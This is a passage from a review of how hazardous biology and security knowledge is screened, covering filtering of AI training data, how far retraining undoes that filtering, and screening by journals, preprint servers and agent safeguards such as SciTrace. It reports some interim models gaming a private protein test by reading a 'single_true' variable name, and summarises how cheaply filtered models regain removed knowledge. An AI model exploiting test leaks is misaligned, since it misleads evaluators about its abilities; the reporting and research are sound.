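The threshold can also vary by user. Among verified scientists, hazardous requests are probably rarer and false alarms do more damage, so there is reason to flag less. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a biology model that only approved organizations can use. OpenAI trained it to answer sophisticated biology questions and does not use automated monitors to block its answers in real time. The model still refuses malicious requests that would help someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI monitors for misuse after granting access. Vetting users partly replaces a strict threshold, so safety depends on how good the vetting is.

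### Secret test sets

Many of the figures above come from tests that are not public. Quan and colleagues published their code but release the requests and the trained classifier only to researchers whose applications they have reviewed. OpenAI shared its three detailed threat scenarios with selected outside experts but did not publish them because they might be information hazards.

There are good reasons for this secrecy. Like a blocklist, a set of hazardous requests with expert labels is an attention hazard. Publication can also make a test unreliable, because developers may train a model on the questions, deliberately or by downloading a web page that contains them, and the model may then do well on those questions and badly on others. Someone with both the test and the classifier could also find which hazardous texts it misses.

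But outsiders who can't see a test can't check its labels. They don't know whether the "harmless" items closely resemble hazardous ones or come from unrelated fields, a difference that moved the false positive rate of one of Quan and colleagues' classifiers from under 1% to around 40%. They also can't look for near-copies of the training data or run a rival classifier on the same items. SafeSci's data are public, so a biologist who disagrees with its division into knowledge and risk can relabel the questions, which Zhu and colleagues encourage. The drawback of publishing the data is that developers can train on them.

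Private tests can also contain flaws that only insiders can find. OpenAI describes a private test in which a model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one was correct each time, but the test was meant to hide this from the model. Some interim versions of Astra inferred it from a variable name in the test environment that contained "single_true". OpenAI found the leak by reading the models' transcripts and has retired the test, partly for this reason.

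Outside testers with their own secret questions, such as SecureBio, are a partial remedy, since a developer cannot easily tune a model to questions it has never seen. The public still has to trust the tester's labels. Developers and testers could also publish the harmless half of a test, which is much less dangerous than the hazardous half, though it would give some idea of where the boundary between them lies. If they also reported the number of items of each kind, how closely the expert labellers agreed, and how similar the test items are to the training data, readers could check the false positive rate directly and judge how far to trust the recall.

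## What removing text from training data does to AI models

Recall, precision and F1 compare a program's decisions with labels. A developer can also test a training-data filter without labeling any documents. The developer trains one model on all the text and another on the filtered text, keeps everything else the same, and gives both models the same questions. If the filter found the hazardous documents, the second model should do worse than the first on questions about the hazard and about as well on other questions.

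Suppose the librarian trains one model on all 10,000 newsletters and another on only the issues that pass the filter. If both models can give a stranger the location of the key to the blue house, the filter missed at least one note about it, and catching the others made little difference. If only the first model can give the location, but the second also can't answer questions about when to prune roses, the filter removed too much. Unlike recall, which counts every miss equally, this test detects only the misses that the model learned something from.

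The test does not show which documents the filter missed, and it is uninformative if the unfiltered model is too small to have learned the hazardous facts. Training is expensive, so most researchers train only one model for each filter. Chance differences between two training runs can then look like effects of the filter.

### Less knowledge of the hazard

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. One model trained on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text, a little of which was repeated to replace what the filter had removed. Because the models had the same design and settings, any consistent difference between them should come from the text.

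The team tested proxy knowledge with four-option questions from WMDP in two formats. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt listed all four answers and the model picked one. In the other version, the team measured how well the model predicted each answer separately as a continuation of the question, and counted the best-predicted answer as its choice. Guessing gives 25% accuracy in both versions.

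| Filter | Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | Proxy knowledge, answers scored separately | Average | General knowledge, four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 39.66% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist alone (the "strong" filter) | 35.37% | 24.44% | 29.90% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added in the last phase | 33.99% | 26.77% | 30.38% | 57.88% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.25% | 25.74% | 30.50% | 57.37% |

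The strong filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. With it, average proxy knowledge fell from 39.7% to 29.9%, while general knowledge fell by about half a point. Adding the classifier throughout restored many documents but raised proxy knowledge by only 0.6 points, which fits the earlier evidence that most of what the blocklist flags is harmless.

Small differences in the table may mean little. The third model's general score is almost two points higher than the unfiltered model's, mainly because it scored seven points higher on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. It is hard to see why removing biology papers would help with that. The drop in proxy knowledge is more convincing because it occurs in all the filtered models and is about nine or ten points each time.

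The two versions of the test give different estimates of how much proxy knowledge is left. The model with the strong filter did no better than guessing when a program scored the answers separately, but it scored ten points above guessing on multiple choice. It may have kept some knowledge that helps it recognize a right answer, or it may have used clues in the answers that the team failed to remove.

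In a shorter account of the work, O'Brien and colleagues write that they came to see filtering too little as a more common problem than filtering too much, because removing about a tenth of the training documents did their models little harm. That seems right for the abilities they tested. But they also acknowledge that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss, and a general exam contains few questions that would matter to, say, a vaccine researcher.

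### How 2.9 points became 33%

Anthropic's filter, which targeted all CBRN weapons rather than biology alone, had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch and found that filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, although the difference is 2.9 percentage points.

The larger figure comes from subtracting the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

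relative score = (accuracy with filtering − 25%) ÷ (accuracy without filtering − 25%)

The filtered model scored 30.8% and the unfiltered model 33.7%, which are 5.8 and 8.7 points above the 25% expected from chance. The filtered model therefore kept about two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance (5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67). Subtracting the 25% makes sense if we suppose that a model answers some questions reliably and picks at random on the rest. To score 33.7%, it has to answer about 11.6 questions in every 100 reliably and get a quarter of the other 88.4 right by chance. To score 30.8%, it has to answer only about 7.7 reliably, which is a third fewer, even though the score is less than a tenth lower.

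The 33% reduction is also less certain than it looks because it is a ratio of two small differences. Chen and colleagues report an uncertainty of ±0.4 points for each accuracy. If that is a standard error, the true reduction could plausibly be between about 22% and 44%.

By the same formula, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed about 67% of their model's advantage over guessing. This does not prove that it was the better filter, because the two teams used different models and selections of questions. Anthropic also chose a threshold that caused no significant drop in any of its tests of harmless abilities, which covered chemistry and biology, prose, computer code, mathematics and general knowledge. A lower threshold might have removed more of both hazardous and harmless knowledge.

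Chen and colleagues discovered the prompted classifier's weakness only by training a model. When they added the classifier to the filter, the model did slightly better on the weapons questions than with no filter. If they had looked only at F1, they would have had every reason to think the classifier was an improvement, because it had the best score on synthetic documents.

A poor filter should leave a model's knowledge unchanged, so the increase in the score may be due to chance. It may also be due to how the team kept its datasets the same size, which was to build the filtered one from a larger pool. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 newsletters in an archive are hazardous, and a bad filter removes 100 harmless ones and none of the hazardous ones. If the librarian then adds 100 newsletters that passed the same filter, about one of them will be hazardous, bringing the archive's total from 10 to about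 11.

### Removing words or whole documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford used their medical classifiers to compare removing individual tokens with removing whole documents. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which they considered too small to show much dangerous ability.

The document filter removed whole web pages, while the token filter kept each page and targeted only the medical words. In the milder version of the token filter, those words stayed in the model's input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In the stricter version, a placeholder replaced them. If a newsletter issue mentioned that the house key is under the flowerpot, the document filter would remove the whole issue. The stricter token filter would leave "The house key is under the ▇▇▇ ▇▇▇" and keep the rest of the issue, including the results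 of the flower show.

The researchers' finding that token filtering does less damage to biology came from models with 521 million parameters, for which they removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They then examined how the effect of filtering changed with size, which they expressed as a *compute slowdown*:

1. They trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted how badly each predicted medical text against the computation used to train it. Both axes were logarithmic.
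2. They measured how badly a filtered model predicted the same text.
3. They used the plot to find how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly.
4. They divided the computation that the filtered model had actually used by that amount.

The largest models trained with the stricter token filter were about as good at medical text as unfiltered models trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. For the document filter, the fraction was about 1/30. One likely reason for the gap is that the document filter left medical passages in pages that were mostly about something else.

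A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a much smaller change in the model's prediction error, because the error falls slowly as computation grows. If the error were proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05 (an invented figure), a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean an error about 56% higher (7,000^0.05 ≈ 1.56), and a 30-fold slowdown would mean one about 19% higher.

The 7,000-fold figure may also be rough. The largest model had about 30 times as many parameters as the smallest. Under the usual rule that the best amount of computation grows with the square of a model's size, the largest would have used about 900 times as much computation. A 7,000-fold slowdown would therefore correspond to an unfiltered model smaller than any the researchers trained, and they would have had to extend their trend line to estimate it.

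Other tests support this conclusion. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other subjects. The team also asked the models common health questions and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge the answers. The token-filtered models were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered one, and one of them wrote that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

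Both filters were more effective in larger models. Without filtering, larger models learn more about medicine, but filtered models have little medical text to learn from, so the gap widens with size. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that a filter misses.

They also tested whether a model that knows no medicine can learn to refuse medical questions. In Maini and colleagues' study of toxic web pages, deleting the doubtful pages had made models slightly more willing to comply with harmful requests. In this test, models trained with the stricter token filter refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without noticeably refusing more ordinary questions. Models trained with the document filter did badly because they refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical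 ones.

Rathi and Radford think refusing was easy for the token-filtered models because they only had to distinguish words they had been trained to predict from words they had not. Recognizing toxic text is harder because most of its words are familiar. But the filtered models were poor at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another. A developer who filtered out all dangerous biology might therefore be able to teach a model to refuse all questions on the subject, but not to refuse only some of them.

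### How long the effect lasts

If a company keeps its model on its own computers, a filter only has to keep knowledge out during the company's training. But anyone can download the *weights* of an open-weight model, the numbers that make up the model, and train it further on any data. Filtering withstands this further training better than most safeguards that developers add after the original training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models still knew less than the unfiltered one after long retraining on the kind of text the filter had removed. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid a rival safeguard but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

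O'Brien and colleagues call this *tamper resistance* rather than robustness because they do not expect filtering to withstand unlimited retraining on good data. Two later studies suggest that, on at least some measures, very little retraining can undo the effects of filtering.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi again used medicine as a stand-in and trained models with up to about a billion parameters. They measured how much retraining on medical articles each filtered model needed to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. The largest document-filtered model needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly one part in 200,000 of its original training.

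This is consistent with the 30-fold and 7,000-fold slowdowns, because those figures come from comparing models trained from scratch on general web text. In retraining, the model has already learned English and a good deal of biology, and all the new training text is about medicine.

A hundred thousand tokens is also only about as much text as a short novel, which is too little to learn medicine from. The model probably picked up mostly the style and vocabulary of medical articles, which would help it predict them. The unfiltered model had learned from web pages, so it lacked this advantage. O'Brien and colleagues tested factual questions instead, which may be one reason their models seemed so much harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi's result therefore shows that the measured gap closes quickly, but not that the model has regained the facts.

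Their own method adds a second defense by periodically training the model, during its original training, to predict some of the removed medical documents worse. In the largest model, this raised the retraining needed to about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as much as after filtering alone, with almost no harm to general text prediction. The advantage grew with model size. Still, 2.1 million tokens is only 0.01% of the original training, and retraining eventually closed the gap for every method they tested. Undoing the token filter took only about twice as much retraining as undoing the document filter. In Rathi and Radford's test the ratio was closer to nine, so the benefit of token filtering may depend a lot on the details.

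In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. These models are trained on proteins, which are chains of amino acids, instead of text. They learn by predicting hidden amino acids in a chain, much as a language model might predict missing words.

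Filtering proteins from training data avoids most of the labelling problems that affect text filters, because public databases record which organism a protein comes from. With these labels, filtering made the models worse at filling gaps in viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The team also tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations, a skill that improves as models grow. With all viral proteins removed, the models gained only 36% of the usual improvement for viral proteins (with a wide margin of error, from 13% to 60%) and 99% of it for other proteins. Most of the loss on viral proteins came from a single family of viruses.

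Retraining on the removed proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance, and cost less than $80 in computing time even for the largest model. Better classifiers would not have prevented this recovery, since the filter already made few mistakes. The cost of retraining rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a retraining run like those in O'Brien and colleagues' tests would also cost less than $100. However, O'Brien and colleagues report that such runs left their models' knowledge below the unfiltered level. The estimate also assumes that somebody already has suitable data and the skill to use it, so data may be the scarcer resource. The protein models learned little about a family of viruses from data on other families, which gives some support to the access controls that Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues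 propose for new data. Such controls come too late for proteins already in public databases.

### When the information comes with the question

A user can also supply the missing information without retraining the model. A model that never read where the blue house's key is hidden can still answer questions about the hiding place if someone pastes the newsletter that describes it into the conversation.

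O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered and unfiltered models on 1,000 questions that a language model had written from the abstracts of WMDP papers. The "closed-book" prompts contained only the question, while the "open-book" prompts also included the abstract with the answer. A filtered model did little better than guessing on the closed-book version but almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book version, which shows that filtering had removed facts but left the model able to read and reason.

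Adding a safeguard called *circuit breaking* lowered the open-book scores. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its internal processing of hazardous text is disrupted. It complements filtering because it targets how a model uses information, while filtering limits what the model remembers. However, no combination of safeguards in the study withstood attacks that both retrained the model and supplied it with the information.

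O'Brien and colleagues add that people who can find the hazardous document can read it themselves, so the model may give them little extra help. This argument was stronger in 2025, when models mostly answered questions, than it is now that models can carry out long technical tasks with the documents they receive. Companies that control access to their models could make use of the same weakness by keeping dual-use papers out of the training data and putting them in a separate database that the model may consult only when it works for a vetted scientist.

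### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot reported a similar comparison on a far larger model, though for hacking rather than biology. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, some 400 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues' models. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of the public version. It then tested how often models could exploit real software flaws:

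| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The reduction in hacking ability reported in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) is modest. The share of failed tasks doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept more than four fifths of the improvement over its predecessor. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and by its own figures the released model is slightly behind DeepSeek's. Outsiders cannot check these figures because the test is the company's own.

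The ability may have survived partly because Moonshot removed the data late in training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model builds on the same base as Kimi K3, and that Moonshot removed security-related data from two later stages of training. Anything the base model had already learned about security would still be there. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the data from the start of training.

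Hacking skills may also be harder to remove than facts about biology. A WMDP question often depends on a result that appears in relatively few papers, whereas finding a flaw in a program depends largely on understanding code, and Moonshot deliberately kept its general coding tasks. Maier notes that nobody had set out to teach the model to hack and that the skill came with broad training in programming.

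The test also resembles an open-book exam, since the model receives the program's source code and a short hint. It has to work out the rest by reasoning and trial and error, which large models do well. This may be why the results do not follow the trend in Rathi and Radford's small models, where filtering became more effective as model size increased. Moonshot's comparison cannot separate these explanations. To do that, somebody would have to train a model of similar size without security-related text from the beginning and test it both on facts about security and on tasks that supply the code.

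## Screening by journals, preprint servers, funders and AI writing systems

Journals and preprint servers still rely on people to screen papers for hazardous information. They have to decide about one paper at a time, often within days, and cannot test their screening by training an AI model on the results. The public policies of publishers, preprint servers and funders describe expert readers and lists of questions. Where these policies mention software, it is used for purposes other than this screening.

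### Current policies

Under the publisher Springer's rules, on its page *Dual Use Research of Concern*, editors may seek expert advice on a worrying manuscript or ask reviewers to assess its dual-use risk specifically. Springer declines to publish if the risk of misuse outweighs the benefit, and may correct, retract or remove a published paper. Greene, Brink and colleagues (2023) report in *The Biorisk Management Casebook* that *Science* and the American Society for Microbiology also outline their dual-use reviews on their websites. Both have published controversial papers alongside editorials explaining the decision. Such extra review remains optional for journals under the 2026 US policy.

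bioRxiv (2022) describes two rounds of screening. In the first, staff check that a manuscript is complete and is a research paper, and software compares its text with material already online to catch plagiarism and duplicates. In the second, volunteer scientists ask whether the paper is biology and whether posting it could harm the public. Staff discuss doubtful papers with the founders or outside advisers if necessary, and may return them to the authors or decline them. All this usually takes one or two days. About 5% of submissions fail, but that figure covers every reason for rejection, so the share that were hazardous is unknown. The account does not mention dual-use research by name, and its example of harmful content is a paper disputing the link between tobacco and cancer.

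medRxiv, a similar server for health research, does list DURC among the content it screens for. It accepts papers only in English because it can't screen for dangerous content in other languages. Sharma and colleagues argue that preprint servers let researchers bypass stricter journals, and that policies, including bioRxiv's, have not been meaningfully updated since the rise of generative AI.

The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative published *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026) for funders. Reviewers apply it only to shortlisted proposals, after judging their scientific merit. They first check quickly whether the work involves a pathogen of known epidemic risk, could make an agent more harmful on a large scale, or involves an agent whose risk is unknown. If none of these applies, the proposal needs no further biosecurity or biosafety assessment. Otherwise, reviewers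 weigh risks against benefits and ask whether a safer study could achieve the same thing. They also check that the scientists have a plan for handling sensitive results before publication, and another for pausing work and telling the funder if they make unexpected dangerous findings.

Some organizations may use software to look for hazards without saying so in these policies. Some told Greene and colleagues that describing their checks in detail could help researchers evade those checks. Funders were especially reluctant to talk. Large government funders in two countries hesitated to share anything not already public, and several philanthropic funders agreed only to unattributed interviews.

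### A trial of author disclosure

Journals can also ask authors whether anyone has reviewed their work for possible misuse. A group of journals tried this between 2017 and 2019 as part of the Materials Design Analysis Reporting (MDAR) framework. MDAR mainly asked authors to describe their materials, data and methods well enough for others to repeat the work. According to Greene and colleagues, it also included a free-text box for authors to say whether their project had been subject to oversight for dual use research of concern (DURC).

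*The MDAR (Materials Design Analysis Reporting) Framework for transparent reporting* (Macleod, Collings and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of the framework's 42-item checklist. Staff at 13 journals and publishing platforms used the checklist on 289 manuscripts, taking 24 minutes on average (median 15). Of the 211 authors who gave feedback, 80% found it at least somewhat helpful, as did 84% of 33 editorial staff. The paper reports results for the whole checklist but not separately for the dual-use question, so readers can't tell how many authors declared a review or whether any declaration affected an editor's decision.

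Two independent assessors checked 89 of the manuscripts and agreed no better than chance on some fairly factual items, such as where microbes came from and the details of ethical approval. They would probably have found it even harder to agree on whether a dual-use review had been adequate.

Greene and colleagues consider the dual-use part of the trial weak for three reasons. The free-text box was too unstructured to capture how anyone had assessed or reduced the risks. Authors had to do the reporting themselves, with little guidance on what to include. The question also came at publication, when the experiment was over and funders could no longer use the answer.

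Editors learn little from a form that only asks whether a paper has been checked for security risks, because answers such as "yes" or "not applicable" don't show how it was checked. A better form would ask who checked the paper, what concerned them and what they changed. Greene and colleagues propose a similar set of questions about research projects, starting at the funding stage and continuing through publication. Software could also use the answers, for instance to prioritize papers that nobody has reviewed.

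### From a flag to a decision

Sharma and colleagues' collection of bioRxiv preprints works out at about 72 a day. If a specialist has time to read only three of each day's papers closely, a program that ranks papers is more useful than one that marks ten of them "unsafe" in no particular order. For each paper, the specialist also needs to see what caused the flag. In the newsletter example, the editor might see this:

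| Part of the flag | What the editor sees |
|---|---|
| Passage | "The house key is under the third flowerpot." |
| Reason | Gives an exact hiding place, and an earlier sentence identifies the house |
| Score | Usable by a stranger: 4 out of 5 |
| Not checked | Whether the key is still there |

The passage lets the editor check the program's reasoning in seconds. The earlier sentence also matters, because a burglar can't use the flowerpot without knowing which house it belongs to.

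If the editor is inclined to reject or cut the item, a second person should read it, preferably before seeing the editor's verdict. That person may be hard to find, as Greene and colleagues report that some organizations struggle to identify suitable experts. They propose a searchable database, run by an intermediary, that would match experts with requests.

The author may know something that neither reader does, such as that the locks have been changed. bioRxiv sometimes returns a manuscript so that its authors can address concerns, but bioRxiv's account describes no appeal to an independent person. Someone who did not make the first decision should hear the appeal, and the author has to know which passage caused the problem. Editors should also record the outcome. Greene and colleagues found that organizations rarely document their practices formally, which makes it hard to learn from earlier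 cases. A record of overturned flags would also provide labelled examples of the harmless papers that a classifier is most likely to misclassify.

Sharma and colleagues suggest an alternative to publishing or rejecting a paper outright, which is to publish an open summary and control access to high-risk methods. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a related proposal for biological AI tools, in which access depends on the tool's risk. medRxiv already does something similar to protect patients' privacy. Authors must remove data that could identify a patient, but can invite readers to ask them for access. For hazardous methods, this would leave authors to vet strangers, so a trusted institution would be a better gatekeeper. The H5N1 papers show that somebody has to set up a way to share restricted methods before a journal needs it.

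### Tests on government records

Officials who release government records also screen text for sensitive information. Freedom of information laws give citizens a right to documents but let agencies black out sensitive parts, so someone has to read every page first. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) cites a 2020 study in which a classifier's predictions made human reviewers substantially faster and more accurate. This is the most direct evidence that automated flags can help reviewers, although it comes from government records rather than scientific text.

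In a study published in May 2026, Larooij and Graus tested whether a small language model could find sentences that US agencies may withhold as *deliberative*, meaning that they contain opinions or advice given before a decision. The test used 4,502 sentences from the files of two Clinton White House officials. Reviewers had labelled 29% of the sentences as deliberative.

Larooij and Graus compared Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that ran on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model that runs on Google's computers. They tried eight ways of prompting each model. The simplest was to ask whether a sentence was deliberative. Another made the model reason first about whether a decision was still open and then about whether the sentence expressed an opinion. A third added five examples that the model had got wrong, always from a different batch of documents.

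They considered a missed sentence worse than a false alarm, so they relied mainly on recall and the *F2 score*, which gives recall more weight than F1 does:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

| Method | Precision | Recall | F2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, from earlier work | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| BERT, a small trained classifier, from earlier work | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
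| Qwen, simple question | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Qwen, reasoning in steps | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, steps and difficult examples | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, majority vote of up to three copies | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemini, simple question | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

With the right prompt, the local model performed almost as well as the commercial one. At its best, it would have found about 1,030 of the 1,291 deliberative sentences, missed about 260 and wrongly flagged about 870 others. A person would still have to read the flagged sentences and look for the missed ones.

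It is less clear whether Qwen is better than BERT. Qwen correctly found more sentences partly because it flagged more overall, and BERT might also have found more with a lower threshold. BERT also had a higher F1 score (0.72 against 0.65). But BERT's test was easier, because it had trained on sentences from the same officials and possibly the same documents. On the batch that was hardest for earlier classifiers, Qwen's recall was 75% and BERT's was 57%, with roughly similar precision.

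The study also gives reason for caution about second readers. In some tests, one copy of a model made a decision, a second criticized it and a third settled any disagreement. Larooij and Graus examined 1,538 cases in which the third copy sided with the critic. The critic had removed 1,087 flags, of which 611 were false alarms and 476 were correct. It had added 451 flags, of which 129 were correct. Overall, the critic corrected 740 wrong decisions but reversed 798 right ones. Human experts may do better, but a screener most concerned about missing hazards could require two readers to agree before clearing a serious flag.

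These scores may not carry over to hazardous science, because deliberative sentences often have recognizable wording and a hazardous method may not. Of the deliberative sentences that every version of the prompt got right, 85% contained a first-person word such as "I" or "we", and 75% contained a verb such as "could" or "should". The reviewers also labelled each sentence on its own, whereas a scientific hazard may depend on several passages.

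### Why confidential manuscripts favour local models

Larooij and Graus chose a small model because agencies often can't send uncleared documents to an outside company, for legal or political reasons. Journals have a similar problem, since authors submit unpublished results in confidence. Sending a manuscript to a commercial model also creates another copy outside the journal's control, which could leak any hazardous information it contains. A preprint server has less to protect, because most of its papers become public within days, but it would least want extra copies of the papers it declines.

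A local model can run on a computer with no internet connection. It also changes only when the journal replaces it, so its screening threshold stays valid for longer. A commercial model might refuse to read a paper about a dangerous pathogen, as happened when Turner used AI agents to check a biosecurity review.

The main drawback is that small models may know too little biology to recognize an unusual hazard. Nobody appears to have published a test of one on expert-labeled dual-use manuscripts. A journal that switched to a local model would also need to set a new threshold.

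### SciTrace and drafts written by AI

AI research agents can now propose a study, run computer experiments and write the paper. Unlike a journal, a screener built into such an agent can check the earlier steps as well as the final draft. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this information, built on SafeScientist, a 2025 research agent that runs separate safety checks at each stage but does not pass warnings from one stage to the next.

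SciTrace divides the work among four stages: Thinker, Experimenter, Writer and Reviewer. At each stage, a language model assigns one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "block", and recommends whether to proceed, modify, flag or stop. The system records these assessments. When the Writer produces a draft, the model reads it together with the earlier warnings, looks for details that someone could misuse, and checks that the draft includes suitable safety caveats. The Reviewer stage then makes a final ethical assessment with the whole record available.

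The overall risk level is the highest one recorded so far, and it rises one more step if certain kinds of risk occur together. This preserves early warnings, but a mistaken warning at the Thinker stage will also stay on a harmless draft to the end unless someone can remove it.

A second component checks each use of an outside tool, such as a database search, in light of the searches before it. Suppose an agent is researching a newsletter article. It looks up which families are on holiday, then their addresses, then which houses have no dog. Each search could be innocent, but together they make a burglar's list. SciTrace scores the latest search like this:

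s = 0.4 × harmful request + 0.4 × dangerous combination + t

The first two terms are 1 for yes and 0 for no, and t is 0, 0.1 or 0.2 depending on how unsafe the search is by itself. SciTrace blocks the search if s is above 0.5, suggests a safer alternative if s is from 0.4 to 0.5, and otherwise allows it. The search for houses without dogs would score 0.4 if only the combination was dangerous, so the agent would have to try something safer. Even a search for a plainly harmful purpose scores only 0.4 if the checker finds nothing else wrong.

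Swaminathan and colleagues tested the system on 240 risky research tasks and 120 tasks involving risky tool use, in six fields:

| Model inside the agent | Risky tasks rejected, SafeScientist | Risky tasks rejected, SciTrace | Safe tool use, SafeScientist | Safe tool use, SciTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85% | 92% | 76.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87% | 93% | 78.1% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88% | 94% | 79.5% | 93.8% |
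| GPT-4o | 90% | 95% | 81.2% | 94.7% |

Without added safeguards, the same models rejected at most 2% of the tasks. The team also identified 80 tasks in which SafeScientist had approved every step but GPT-4o judged the whole sequence unsafe. SciTrace caught 63 of them. It did worst in information science, where it caught 9 of 14. One of its misses was a series of searches that together built a private profile of an employee.

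All the tasks were risky, so the test cannot measure a false positive rate. An agent that rejected everything would score 100%. Swaminathan and colleagues argue that SciTrace does not simply refuse more, because ratings of its scientific output rose slightly and safe completions increased by 19.2 percentage points. But if 93% of tasks were rejected, at most 7% can have been completed, so these figures must use different tasks or definitions. A test on ordinary research projects would show more directly whether SciTrace simply refuses more.

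It is also unclear how well the check on drafts works, because the team did not score it separately. Adding all four stage checks, including the Writer's, but not the tool checker raised the rejection rate with Qwen2.5 from 87% to 89.5%. GPT-4o judged safety, and in an informal comparison on 60 tasks its scores matched human ratings better in biology and chemistry (a correlation of about 0.81) than in physics and materials science (0.62). SciTrace added 37% to 44% to the running time, a modest increase for an agent that finishes in minutes.

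### Publishing or withholding

One argument for open publication is what research has already achieved. *A simple benefit assessment framework to support decisions on human pathogen research* (2024) describes work on human pathogens as having a "profoundly successful track record" of improving health. Scientists need full methods to repeat a result, find its errors and build on it. They also can't always tell in advance who will need a detail, and the first laboratory to see an outbreak may lack the right contacts to get it. Harris (2016) told a National Academies committee that policy on communicating DURC should not impede the free flow of fundamental research results.

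The case for withholding is that a journal can still publish a useful result a year late, but practically can't recall a dangerous one. Most readers want a paper's conclusions and will never repeat the experiment, so restricting a few details may affect them little. Sharma and colleagues add that language models can now summarize and adapt technical text for people with limited expertise. Details that once helped only specialists may therefore help more people, which weakens the old argument that misuse takes rare skills.

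Much of the disagreement is about who needs the details and how soon. A journal can easily supply them privately to a dozen specialists, but if hundreds of laboratories need them during an outbreak, a restricted channel would be hard to run and delay could lead to deaths. The burden of proof also matters because benefits and harms are both hard to predict. Springer's policy allows hazardous information to be published only if the benefits outweigh the risks. An editor who can estimate neither would have to reject the paper under that rule, but would publish it if rejection required proof of harm.

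### Objections to screening

Even people who accept that some details should stay private may object to screening, because a list of flagged papers could guide someone who wants to cause harm (an attention hazard). *Biosecurity Dual Use Screening*, an online proposal to screen preprints, concedes that the project might help malicious users but argues that the risk is manageable and the benefits are greater. Screening before publication is safer, because a declined paper does not become public and the server need not announce why. For papers already online, screeners can publish totals and keep the titles private. Refusing to make such lists would not stop others from making them, since a small team like Sharma and colleagues' can screen public preprints without a server's help. But a list that experts have checked would be much more useful to an attacker than a program's raw output, so it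 needs stronger protection.

Redaction after publication often comes too late. medRxiv says its preprints have a permanent digital presence because other services index them. If an author withdraws a preprint, the original stays available, marked "Withdrawn". The server has removed papers entirely only in extremely rare cases, for legal or safety reasons. Late removal can still keep a paper from casual readers and out of some future training data, but it may draw attention to surviving copies. These limits are a reason to screen earlier, during the day or two before a preprint goes online or, better still, when a funder first reviews the project. Authors can still post a declined paper elsewhere, so screening by one server achieves little unless others have similar rules.

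Screening may also deter useful research. A young scientist who expects months of questions about a virus might choose a safer subject, and no one would know if that choice had prevented a vaccine. NTI's guidance reduces this risk by letting low-risk proposals through after a few questions. It also suggests that funders consider paying for better safety measures instead of rejecting a project. These precautions are sensible, but measuring how many scientists are still deterred would require comparing what researchers propose before and after a funder introduces screening.

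Officials could also use the same tools for purposes other than hazard screening. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has used software to scan grants for terms that might conflict with the Trump administration's priorities. According to NOTUS's *NIH Pauses New Funding for Grants That Include ‘Health Equity,’ ‘Structural Racism’*, guidance to staff listed those two phrases as ones to replace with measurable scientific concepts. If the software flagged a grant, staff had to evaluate it by hand, and NIH would issue no new funding until they had resolved every conflict.

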